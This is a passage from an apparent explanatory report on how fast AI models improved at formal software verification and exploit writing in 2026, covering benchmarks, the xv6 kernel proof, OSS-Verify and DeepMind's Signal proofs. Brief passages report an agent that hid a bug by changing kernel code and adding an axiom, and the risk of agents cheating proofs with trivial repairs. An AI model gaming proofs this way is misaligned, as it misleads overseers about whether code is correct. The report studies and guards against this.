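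But AISI can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had experts attempt just over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. It also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows in the simulated network attacks. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The figures therefore show how fast models improved with a fixed token limit up to early 2026, but not the length of the longest tasks the best models can now complete.

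The amount of money a model could steal is a less suitable measure of progress. Cheng and colleagues had models attack copies of 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and added up what each model could have stolen. The total for Anthropic's newest models doubled every 0.7 months and reached $35 million with Mythos Preview. That growth can't continue on these contracts, because Mythos Preview had already broken into all 12 and there was little left to steal. Another year at the same rate would multiply the total by about 145,000, to roughly $5 trillion. The total also depends on how much money each contract held, so one large contract can make a slightly better model look far more capable.

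Percentages such as the CyberGym score can't grow exponentially for long because they can't exceed 100%, and faulty tasks may put the real limit lower. The number of flaws found has no such limit, but it rises when companies spend more and falls when earlier searches have found the easy ones. It can show progress in AI only if the searches cost the same and start from equally well-checked code.

One large jump isn't enough to tell whether progress has become permanently faster, even with a suitable measure. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded from an index of general ability that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend up once and that later models, up to Mythos 5.1, had improved at about the earlier rate. The index doesn't measure security skills separately, and the conclusion predates Mythos 5.2.

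## How fast has AI improved at proving software correct?

AISI's time horizon has no established counterpart for proofs, so the record consists of benchmark scores and a few larger projects. The scores depend heavily on how much of the work the model has to do. *P³* (2026), a paper about planning code and proofs together, distinguishes three tasks:

- **Proof only:** people supply the code and the specification.
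- **Code and proof:** people supply only the specification.
- **Specification, code and proof:** the model gets a description in ordinary language.

For the proof-only task, a model might receive the finished copying function and the claim that the function never writes outside its 64-byte buffer. If the model had to write everything, it would receive a request for a function that copies a message safely and would have to work out what "safely" means.

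### Benchmark scores

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) introduced the largest test of writing code together with its proof, with more than 12,000 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Lean was the hardest, and models solved only 27% of its tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks, including VERINA, a collection of 189 problems about algorithms, data structures and mathematics.

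CLEVER tests whether a model can write the specification, code and proof for 161 short programming problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters retested it with AI agents (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026). VeriContest, published in May 2026, contains about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues completed its proof-only task in October (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026).

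| Benchmark | The model writes | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof | 68% (2024) | 89.2% (2025) |
| VeriContest | Proof | 13.95% (May 2026) | 100% (October 2026) |
| Vericoding, 423 Lean tasks | Code and proof | 22.5% (2025) | 95.0% (May 2026) |
| VERINA, 189 of those tasks | Code and proof | 25.4%, nine models combined (2025) | 96.3% (May 2026) |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proof | 0.6% (2025) | 36.6% (May 2026) |

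Much of the rise on the vericoding tasks came from using the models differently. Using the original method, with reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the 423 tasks, barely more than GPT-5 had in 2025. Yao then let it reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, it solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten calls to the model per task and 95.0% with 50. The extra calls helped most on the 62 tasks involving arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography relies on. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of these with ten calls and 54 with 50. The choice of model also mattered, as the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved only 57.0% of all the tasks with 50 calls.

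Proof-only results on VERINA show a similar gap. According to *Eureka* (2026), general-purpose models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of the theorems with 128 separate attempts at each. Four agent systems that revised their proofs using Lean's error messages each proved at least 84.7%. One of them, also called Eureka, did so with an openly available model.

The two VeriContest scores come from different methods. In May, GPT-5.5 had one attempt to write each proof in Verus. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote its proofs in Lean and could test any number of drafts within three hours. It proved all 1,325 theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues had derived from the problems, at a median cost of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per proof. The change of language doesn't explain the whole rise, because Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when it used Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues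 were testing their own company's verifier, but Lean checked every proof.

Small models improved as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 43 attempts on a sample of ten VeriContest theorems and proved none of them. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight of the ten at its lowest reasoning setting and all ten at every other setting.

CLEVER's later score is low mainly because the benchmark contains errors. A model's specification counts only if the model proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by the benchmark's creators. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the creators accepted every finding. The best agent succeeded on up to 96.2% of the problems whose supplied parts were sound. CLEVER also rejects some good specifications because the problem description allows more than one reading. However, the agents themselves judged whether such specifications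 were valid, and the researchers systematically inspected only the strongest agent's work.

Agents have therefore nearly saturated VERINA, the 423 vericoding tasks, VeriContest's proof-only task and the sound part of CLEVER. These benchmarks mostly contain short programs. *AutoSpec* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't systematically test agents on real-world code that a tool has translated into a verification language. NTP4VC takes its tasks from existing verification projects, and *Eureka* reports that no model in the benchmark's original evaluation proved more than 3.0% of the tasks. Unlike the agents, those models didn't use feedback to repair failed proofs, so the result may be weak evidence of what agents can do.

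### How an agent proves a lemma

A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps to prove a larger one. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave lemmas to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and let it choose its own approach:

1. The agent reads the lemma, the definitions it uses and the lemmas that come before it. It often finds a similar lemma and adapts its proof.
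2. It writes a complete proof into the file.
3. Rocq checks the proof one step at a time. If a step fails, the agent receives the line number, the error message and the goal that it still had to prove at that point.
4. The agent repairs the proof and submits it again, up to 30 times, with its earlier attempts still in view.

Suppose the lemma is "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". The agent assumes P and Q, and has to prove Q and then P. If it offers the assumption P as a proof of Q, Rocq rejects that step and shows that Q is still unproved. The agent uses the assumption Q instead. Some steps run forever without producing an error, so the system stops any step that takes longer than 300 seconds and tells the agent where it got stuck.

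When a proof is too complicated to write in one piece, the agent splits off smaller lemmas. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how the AI prover Aleph did this for a function in a cryptographic library. The function performs some subtractions, any of which can fail, and returns the smaller of two numbers. Aleph had to prove that the result never exceeds a given maximum. It first proved that if a sequence of operations succeeds, each operation in it succeeded. Then it proved that the smaller of two numbers a and b is never greater than b. With these two lemmas, it could work through the function line by line.

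A proof about a loop also needs an invariant. Klaus and colleagues still had to find loop invariants by hand, but Opus 5.5 found them itself in the VeriContest proofs. One of the programs there reverses the digits of a number. It keeps the remaining digits in one variable and the reversed digits in another:

(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

The agent's invariant was that moving the remaining digits across always gives the same final answer, here 321. This is true at the start and stays true after every step, so the second variable must contain the answer when no digits remain. The proof took the agent about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

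### General agents against specialised provers

Earlier AI systems for Rocq prescribed how the model should build a proof. Some made it choose one tactic at a time, and others divided each goal by a fixed procedure. Kan and colleagues list eight such systems from 2019 to 2026, which proved 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted.

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues reported that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had proved every lemma they gave it. The largest set was 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, a library for proofs about concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The agent proved 79.2% of them on the first attempt, and the hardest took 28 retries. It worked without human help and used about 380 hours of model time. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard library and all 318 in reglang, a library about the theory of regular languages.

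Only the reglang result can be compared directly with those of earlier provers, because elsewhere they attempted different theorems. They proved barely one in eight theorems in reglang. But they used older models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent gained from choosing its own strategy. A test with the open model Kimi K2.6 suggests that the model itself matters. With the same tools, Kimi proved 40 short lemmas, but elsewhere in the library it often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines, which Opus 4.7 could complete.

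The agent also started with a lot of human work. Experts had already chosen the definitions, divided the theory into lemmas and proved every lemma. Their proofs are public, so the model may have seen them during training, although Kan and colleagues say that its longer proofs differed from the experts' proofs. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that had no Lean proof, but Rocq versions of that material already existed.

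### From lemmas to whole programs

In 2025, a researcher at Galois used Claude Code to write a Lean formalisation of an old paper about concurrent programs. The researcher wrote almost no Lean, instead asking the agent for a plan, assigning it one stage at a time and helping when it got stuck. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines, including 1,232 lines of proof.

The researcher thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The worst mistakes were rare misunderstandings that caused no error message. The agent wrote them into its comments, later treated the comments as correct, and based more work on them.

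In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean library compatible with zlib, which many programs use to compress data. Its central theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. This property is important, but a program that didn't compress anything would also satisfy it.

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) removed human guidance altogether. They gave an agent the requirements for 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design, and asked it to write an interpreter, a program that carries out such instructions in software. Within 30 minutes, the agent wrote the specifications, code and proofs in 1,859 lines of Rocq. A tool then converted the code into C++. The result passed 265 AI-written tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing found no crashes. The proofs don't cover the conversion tool or the 88 lines of C++ that connect the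 interpreter to the outside world.

Nobody reviewed the agent's specifications, which can repeat mistakes in its code. For example, the code and the main specification for the jump instruction that SP1 got wrong use the same helper functions to calculate the new address. If one of those functions extended the 12-bit offset incorrectly, the proof would still succeed. However, the agent separately proved that the last bit of the address is always zero, a check that would have exposed SP1's error.

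The agent failed to finish the same project in Dafny within 30 minutes. Dafny's solver kept timing out without reporting the cause, whereas Rocq displayed what remained to be proved. One run with each tool is too little to show that Rocq is generally better for agents, especially since Opus 5.5 did so well with Verus, which also relies on a solver.

### How much of the xv6 proof did AI write?

In September 2026, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) published *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, which they revised in October. They prove properties of xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof applies to the kernel's machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It covers eight processor cores working at once, interrupts, disk access and sudden power failures.

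One theorem guarantees that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. It doesn't guarantee that the system will respond at all, and the project doesn't prove that one program can't obtain another's data.

The project has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of them, for example by converting the kernel's machine code into Rocq definitions, and AI agents wrote the other 1.27 million. That is about 190 lines for each line of the kernel, although some concern user programs and a reusable framework.

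The agents wrote the proof, but the researchers guided them closely and decided much of its structure. In 102 days the researchers typed 6,058 prompts, or about 60 a day, not counting the roughly 9% of sessions whose records are lost. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and most just told an agent to specify or prove the next function. In the longer ones, the researchers chose abstractions or rejected those that the agents had proposed.

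The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting the researchers' time or the rented computers.

### Where agents still get stuck

AI models still struggle to write good specifications. In VeriContest's original tests, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 48.31% of the problems, but completed the specification, code and proof for only 5.29%. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python and also found that poor specifications limited overall results. These tests did not include some of the newest agents, but the same problem occurred in larger projects.

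In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes formalising a new cryptographic protocol at Succinct, the company behind SP1. The definitions and theorem statements took more human work than the proofs. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there is", which can change what a claim means. For example, "for every lock there is a key that opens it" doesn't mean that one key opens every lock. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would. People still spent only one to two times as long on the formalisation as on the original paper, whereas Dalal considers ten times common.

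Agents have a similar limit with concurrent code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were poor at deciding which part of the kernel should control which shared data, and when to transfer that control. Once people had settled this, the agents could usually write the proofs. This fits the results on Iris, where experts had already made such decisions.

Without a good design, an agent could work for days without getting closer to a proof. In the xv6 project, agents described the file system in terms of individual bytes on the disk, and their specifications became too complicated to use. The researchers had to make the agents reason about files and directories instead. In another case, an agent spent about two days revising a faulty design. Two other agents then reviewed the design in about ten rounds over a few hours, and the original agent finished the proof in another two hours.

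Agents don't always notice when the code makes the statement they are trying to prove false. While trying to verify the xv6 function that allocates files on the disk, an agent missed a bug, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the problem. By contrast, the agents testing CLEVER often recognised faulty specifications and gave counterexamples. CLEVER's programs were much shorter, and the instructions explicitly allowed the agents to report that a task was impossible.

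People can miss an agent's warning even when it is correct. An agent working on xv6 noted, as one item in a long design document, that the theorem about surviving power failures was vacuous because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. The researchers learned of this only when they asked whether all the projects were finished, and they then had to prove a meaningful version.

### Can the two rates be compared?

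Proof writing and exploit writing both improved sharply in 2026, but we can't tell from the available measures which improved faster. The proof score on VeriContest rose from 13.95% to 100% in five months. Exploit writing improved by a similar amount in Anthropic's Firefox test, between two models announced two months apart. The VeriContest gain also reflects a change in method, while both Firefox results came from the same test. Neither test covers the whole job, because people supplied the specifications for VeriContest and the known crashes for the Firefox test.

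Proof length can't replace a time horizon because it isn't a reliable measure of difficulty. The agent-written proof of xv6 is about a thousand times as long as the one in Galois' unfinished test. But when an agent later moved the xv6 project to Lean, the proof became about half as long, even though its difficulty hadn't halved. To calculate a doubling time for proofs, researchers would need to estimate how long experts take to prove each theorem, as AISI does for security tasks, and include theorems that the best agents can't yet prove.

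## What did the largest AI-written proofs of 2026 establish?

In autumn 2026, two projects used AI to write proofs about software that many people already run. In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced about 180 million lines of Rocq for 123 open-source libraries. They proved that certain programs never crash. In November, Google DeepMind announced about 6.5 million lines of Lean for the chat app Signal's message encryption code. It proved that a program built on that code keeps messages secret and protects them from forgery. In both projects, the theorems are about small programs that call a library, and they don't cover everything the library can do.

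### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

A proof requires a specification, and experts would take a long time to write one for each of 123 libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to turn existing tests into theorems instead. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, so they already had test harnesses for fuzzing.

A harness for the 64-byte buffer might take any string of bytes, pass it to the copying function as a message, and stop. The claim that no string crashes the harness is precise enough for a computer to write out as a theorem.

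Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the system, called OSS-Verify, does this:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it also adds AddressSanitizer and a similar tool for undefined behaviour, so that such errors make the program crash instead of going unnoticed.
2. OSS-Verify combines this program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of a running Linux program, and generates the theorem.
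3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library. OSS-Verify then generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and the agent proves that.

The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). It covers every response from the operating system that the model allows and every way of arranging the program in memory. It also rules out endless loops. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The limit is a setting, and raising it means generating the theorem again and repeating the proof.

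Some harnesses test for more than crashes. For example, a harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. A proof that this harness never crashes also shows that compression loses no data.

In total, Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, the functions through which a fuzzer starts a harness.

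### Why the proofs are about compiled code

Because the proofs are about compiled code, they need no formal definition of C and don't depend on the compiler. A complete program's behavior depends only on its machine instructions, the processor and the operating system, so a proof needs models of only those. The method also works for programs in other languages that compile to RISC-V.

The disadvantage is that machine code contains far more detail than source code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

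### What people contributed and what they have to trust

People did little of the work on each proof. OSS-Verify generated the theorems from existing harnesses, so nobody wrote a specification by hand. Researchers were far more involved in the xv6 proof.

Because the agent was allowed to repair the code, it could easily cheat by replacing a function with one that returns immediately, which would never crash but would be useless. The project therefore logged and audited all repairs, penalized the agent for each one, and gave it extra credit for proving which inputs the repair affected.

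Lim and colleagues divide the trusted base into three parts:

- the harness and the exact statement of the theorem
- the models of RISC-V and of a Linux program
- the Rocq checker and everything it runs on, including its compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

All the proofs share the models and the checker, so experts need to examine those only once. The harness is different for every theorem.

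By the time Lim and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and Theorem had released proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries. Outsiders could run the checker on those proofs but had to rely on the project's own claims about the other 91 libraries.

### The difference between the proved program and the installed one

The proofs apply only to copies of the libraries that include the agent's repairs. OSS-Verify's models also exclude multithreaded programs and programs that load a library at startup. According to OpenNET, the proofs don't cover malfunctioning hardware either.

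Most people also run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors rather than RISC-V, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). They also use glibc, the usual Linux library of basic C functions, while the proved programs contain a smaller alternative called musl.

A mistake in ordinary C code usually affects every processor, so a proof for RISC-V is good evidence that the same code is correct on a laptop. It doesn't prove that the laptop's program is correct, because the x86 compiler could introduce an error and the library may contain separate routines for different processors. One such routine made libcrux keys differ between machines.

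Two smaller experiments by Anthropic went beyond proving that software doesn't crash. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that compression format. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the programming language Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Claude's interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements all came from known special cases. The proof can't reveal places where the formal description itself differs from CPython, so comparing the two interpreters was a useful additional test.

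### What DeepMind proved about Signal

DeepMind's AlphaProof Code worked on libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers linked libsignal with a small command-line program that sets up a conversation between two users and exchanges messages. They then compiled everything for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that most phones use.

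The theorems concern four properties of a conversation:

- **Confidentiality:** an attacker can't learn what the messages contain.
- **Authenticity:** an attacker can't pass off a message as coming from one of the two users.
- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the users have exchanged new keys that the attacker doesn't have.

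These are much stronger statements than "the software does not crash." They also go further than the theorem about Signal in Buterin's essay, which covered only an attacker who listens without changing anything.

DeepMind used two established ways of proving that a protocol is secure. A **computational proof** treats the attacker as an algorithm with limited time. In a typical definition of confidentiality, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the sender encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. Random guessing succeeds half the time. The proof shows that any attacker who does noticeably better could also break one of the protocol's building blocks, such as the underlying cipher. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that nobody can break those building blocks.

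A **symbolic proof** assumes that encryption is perfect. The attacker can intercept, copy and combine messages, but can open an encrypted message only with the right key. The proof shows that no combination of these steps gives the attacker the secret. This assumption makes the reasoning simpler, but it leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness in the encryption itself or reveal a secret bit by bit.

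DeepMind's computational proofs cover all four properties against attackers with ordinary computers. They apply to the two main parts of Signal's protocol: PQXDH, which establishes the first shared key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during the conversation. DeepMind has only a symbolic proof against an attacker with a future quantum computer, and it covers only the secrecy of the first exchange. This is the thinnest part of the evidence, although quantum computers are the main reason Signal added its newest methods.

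### How DeepMind divided the work

A fuzz test can't supply Signal's security goals, because a program can reveal every message without crashing. According to *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026), DeepMind had several AI models translate the goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification before the proof work began. Agents based on the model Gemini Carbon then wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them.

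Checking the proofs can't reveal that a specification is too weak, so the expert review was the main protection against that. The agents also marked about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely. DeepMind said the whole project took four weeks.

The theorems have to connect Signal's protocol to individual machine instructions. In effect, they must show that the instructions carry out the protocol as specified, and that any protocol that meets the specification has the four security properties. Researchers have often proved claims of the second kind on paper, but a programming mistake can still make an implementation of a sound protocol insecure. As with OSS-Verify, nobody has to trust the compiler.

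The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines of Lean that contain the security specifications and the model of AArch64. The proofs are about 250 times as long, so reviewers have far less to read than the agents wrote. But 26,000 lines is still a lot to get right, and an error there could make a theorem weaker than it looks, as happened with Cryspen's library. To test for such errors, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and each one violated a theorem. Other projects could reuse the processor model, but not the parts specific to Signal.

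The published line counts differ, and it is unclear why. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which announced the project, mentions over three million lines of proof in its summary. Ganglani gives over six million, and EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million, a figure it takes from the technical paper. The number doesn't affect what the theorems cover, and DeepMind has released the proofs for others to check.

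### What the Signal theorems leave out

A library like libsignal runs only when a program calls it, and a proof about machine code can describe only the behaviour of a complete program. In the real app, that program includes the screens, the contact list, message storage and much of the phone's system software. DeepMind replaced all of this with the small command-line program, which made the task manageable but left the app itself without a proof.

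EconoTimes notes that the theorems don't cover the whole library either, and in particular exclude key generation. If a faulty random number generator produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages, even though every theorem would still be true.

Ganglani points out that DeepMind didn't check for crashes or memory leaks. A proof of confidentiality rules out any memory error in the covered program that would let an attacker read messages, but a program that crashes without revealing anything still satisfies the theorem. OSS-Verify's theorems have the opposite gap, because a program could send its user's password to a stranger and still satisfy them, as long as it ended normally. Both projects could call their programs "formally verified", although a program that meets one standard may fail the other.

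Keles (2026) makes a similar complaint about the term "formal verification" in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but thinks people use the term to mean many different things, and isn't reassured to hear that a system has been formally verified.

WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol, but DeepMind's proof helps their users only if those apps run the same code in the same way, because the theorems are about one compiled program.

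### A first proof for an ordinary Linux program

On 30 October, between the two announcements, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof about a program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover a Linux program that uses x86 and glibc from the moment the system starts it until it ends. The companies began the project in mid-September.

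They also worked with compiled code, but x86 has a far more complicated instruction set than RISC-V. The basic C functions are more complicated too. For example, strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions and four jumps to another place in the code in musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Even a simple program runs about ten times as many different instructions before its own code begins.

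The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, although the theorem limits what the program can do in that case, such as what it can print. The theorem also assumes one specific processor, a system that never refuses memory requests, and no interference from other programs. Like OSS-Verify, Zellic excluded programs that have several threads or load libraries when they start.

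Zellic proved statements about a few programs, while OSS-Verify covered 123 libraries. Zellic's result shows that the same kind of proof is possible on the computers people use, but does not yet show that it is possible at OSS-Verify's scale.

### When a proof covers only one way of using a library

Lim and colleagues object to using fuzz tests as specifications. A fuzzing harness is meant to feed data into a library quickly, and it usually calls the same few functions in the same order. The theorem doesn't cover other programs, which call the library differently.

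They illustrate this with an invented library for reading data. A program opens a stream of data, reads from it as often as needed and then closes it. The library remembers the current position in the stream. Before each read, it should limit the request to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the length of the whole stream as the limit.

Suppose the stream is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes at a time. The first read leaves 24 bytes, but the library compares the second request with 64 instead of 24 and allows all 40. The program therefore reads 16 bytes past the end of the stream and may pick up unrelated data from memory.

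The harness opens a stream, reads from it once, up to 64 bytes, and closes it. On the first read, the remaining data is the whole stream, so the faulty check gives the right result. An agent could correctly prove that this harness never crashes for any input up to 64 MB while the bug remained in the library.

An attacker who sends a malicious file chooses its contents, but the program that opens the file decides which functions to call. If the program uses the library exactly as the harness does, the theorem covers any file below the size limit. In the example, however, programs normally read long files in pieces, so the attacker only has to send a file that is longer than one piece and leaves an incomplete piece at the end.

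The same concern applies to DeepMind's work, although Lim and colleagues don't discuss it. The theorems don't cover a program that calls libsignal in a different order from the command-line program, or with different settings.

### A harness that tries every permitted use

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with a "verification harness", which treats its input as a list of instructions. One byte chooses an operation, such as open, read or close, and the next byte supplies a number, such as how much to read. Since the theorem has to hold for every input, it has to hold for every list of operations, including one with two reads in a row.

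The harness must call functions in an order the library's rules allow. A program that reads from a stream before opening it may crash, and that would be the program's fault. The harness therefore tracks whether a stream is open and skips any operation the rules forbid. Other rules limit the values a program can pass. For example, it mustn't ask for more data than its buffer can hold.

AI agents work out these rules from the library's code and documentation. They write the rules about order in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One rule for the example is

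G(close → X(¬read W open))

Here G means "always", X means "from the next step", ¬ means "not", and "A W B" means that A stays true until B happens, or forever if B never happens. The rule therefore forbids reading after any close until the program opens a stream again. Another agent writes the harness, and a final step checks that the harness enforces the rules. Lim and colleagues then reviewed the harnesses and report that they didn't have to rewrite any.

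They started with the 32 programs that had public OSS-Verify proofs and built harnesses for 29 of them. On average, the original fuzz tests called 22.1% of a library's public functions, while the new harnesses called 89.3%. The results for six of the libraries show how much the fuzz tests varied:

| Library | Purpose | Fuzz test | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
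| bzip2 | compression | 33.3% | 100% |
| zstd | compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | recording network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | reading structured data | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | storing copies of web pages | 0.7% | 71.7% |

These percentages count the functions that a harness calls directly. They don't measure how much of the library's code a proof covers, because a single call to a function that reads a file may run thousands of lines. They can also overstate what a proof covers. For example, the fuzz test for cgif, a small image library, calls every public function but may call them in only one order.

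The invented example shows only that such a gap can exist. Lim and colleagues also found new bugs when they ran the real libraries with their harnesses, which suggests the gap matters in practice, but they don't report the number or severity of the bugs.

### Why nobody has proved the new harnesses yet

Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as challenges for AI provers. These proofs should be harder than those for the fuzz tests, which start with a newly opened library and make a few calls. A verification harness can make any number of calls, and each call can change what the next one does, so the prover needs an invariant that holds for a sequence of any length.

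In the example, the invariant is that the position p never exceeds the stream's length L. It holds when the program opens the stream, because p is then 0. A correct read takes at most L − p bytes, so the new position is at most

p + (L − p) = L

The invariant therefore holds after every read. With the faulty check, the second read moves the position from 40 to 80 in a stream of length 64, so the proof fails and exposes the bug. Real libraries need invariants about many objects in memory at once, and OSS-Verify would need them for the compiled code, where the structure of the original program is hard to recognise. Opus 5.5 has found invariants for short programs. Agents proved many invariants in xv6, but people had made most of the difficult design decisions.

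A verification harness can also be too narrow. The harness in Lim and colleagues' example takes each stream's length from a single byte, so it never opens a stream longer than 255 bytes. It reads at most 63 bytes at a time, although its buffer has room for 64. It also keeps only one stream open at a time, although Lim and colleagues say programs may have several open at once. A proof about this harness would find the bug, but it wouldn't cover every permitted use of the library.

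This makes human review as important for the new harnesses as it was for DeepMind's specifications. The need for review also limits which libraries the method can handle. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each has more than 2,000 public functions, and a harness for so many would be too large for people to review properly. They also left out one of the 32 programs because it was an application with no functions for other programs to call.

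## What happens when proofs and bug hunters meet on the same code?

If a theorem rules out a kind of flaw and the theorem's assumptions hold, no search will find that flaw in the proved code. Testers can check this by attacking proved programs. Researchers can also try to prove the correctness of programs that testers have already searched, to see what the testers missed.

### Fuzzing a proved program

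*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attack by a Claude agent on lean-zip, the compression library that ten other agents had written and verified. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that knowing about the proofs wouldn't make the agent give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six entry points, such as opening a ZIP archive. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known flaws in zlib, and used AddressSanitizer and similar tools to catch memory errors.

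After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory error in the proved code, but it had found two flaws elsewhere. The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, C++ software that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it needs 24 for its own records. A 64-bit processor counts up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again at zero, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the runtime reserved

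(24 + 2^64 − 1) mod 2^64 = 23 bytes

and then let the program read far more data than that into them. A ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger the error by giving 2^64 − 1 as the size of its contents. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this flaw.

The other flaw was in lean-zip's archive header parser, which nobody had proved anything about. The parser requested as much memory as the header specified, without checking that number against the file's size, and crashed when the machine ran out.

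The 106 million runs without a memory error don't rule out an attack, because attackers choose their inputs. Even if the runs were random samples, they would show, with 95% confidence, only that such errors occur in at most about one in 35 million random runs. Only 24 of the 2^64 possible sizes cause the overflow in the runtime, so random sizes would almost never expose it, but one small file is enough to trigger it. The experiment also didn't test an unproved program for comparison, so it doesn't show what 19 hours of the same testing would have found in ordinary C code.

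The proofs explain only part of the clean result. lean-zip's main theorem covers data that the library compressed itself, but an attacker can send data that the library would never produce. Lean is also memory-safe, which prevents ordinary code from writing outside an array even without a proof. The archive code had no theorems, yet its only memory error came from the runtime. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the absence of memory errors to Lean's type system.

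The blog post compares lean-zip with CompCert, which researchers tested in 2011 with Csmith. This tool generates random C programs, and the testers check whether different compilers turn them into programs that give the same results. They found errors in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the source code, but none in its verified optimisation passes. The same study uncovered the oversized number in a PowerPC instruction, which CompCert's model of the processor had wrongly allowed. Here the proofs do explain why the optimisation passes had no known errors, because they show that compilation preserves a program's meaning, which is the property Csmith tests. Csmith did find errors in the optimisation passes of other compilers.

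### Two checkers for the same job

A more controlled comparison concerns eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel. The kernel first checks that each program is safe, but the check is so cautious that it rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might write u bytes to an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − u bytes directly after them. It can never write past the end, because

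u + (800 − u) = 800

However, the kernel tracks the range of each number separately. Both u and 800 − u can be anything from 0 to 800, so it calculates that their sum could reach 1,600 and rejects the program.

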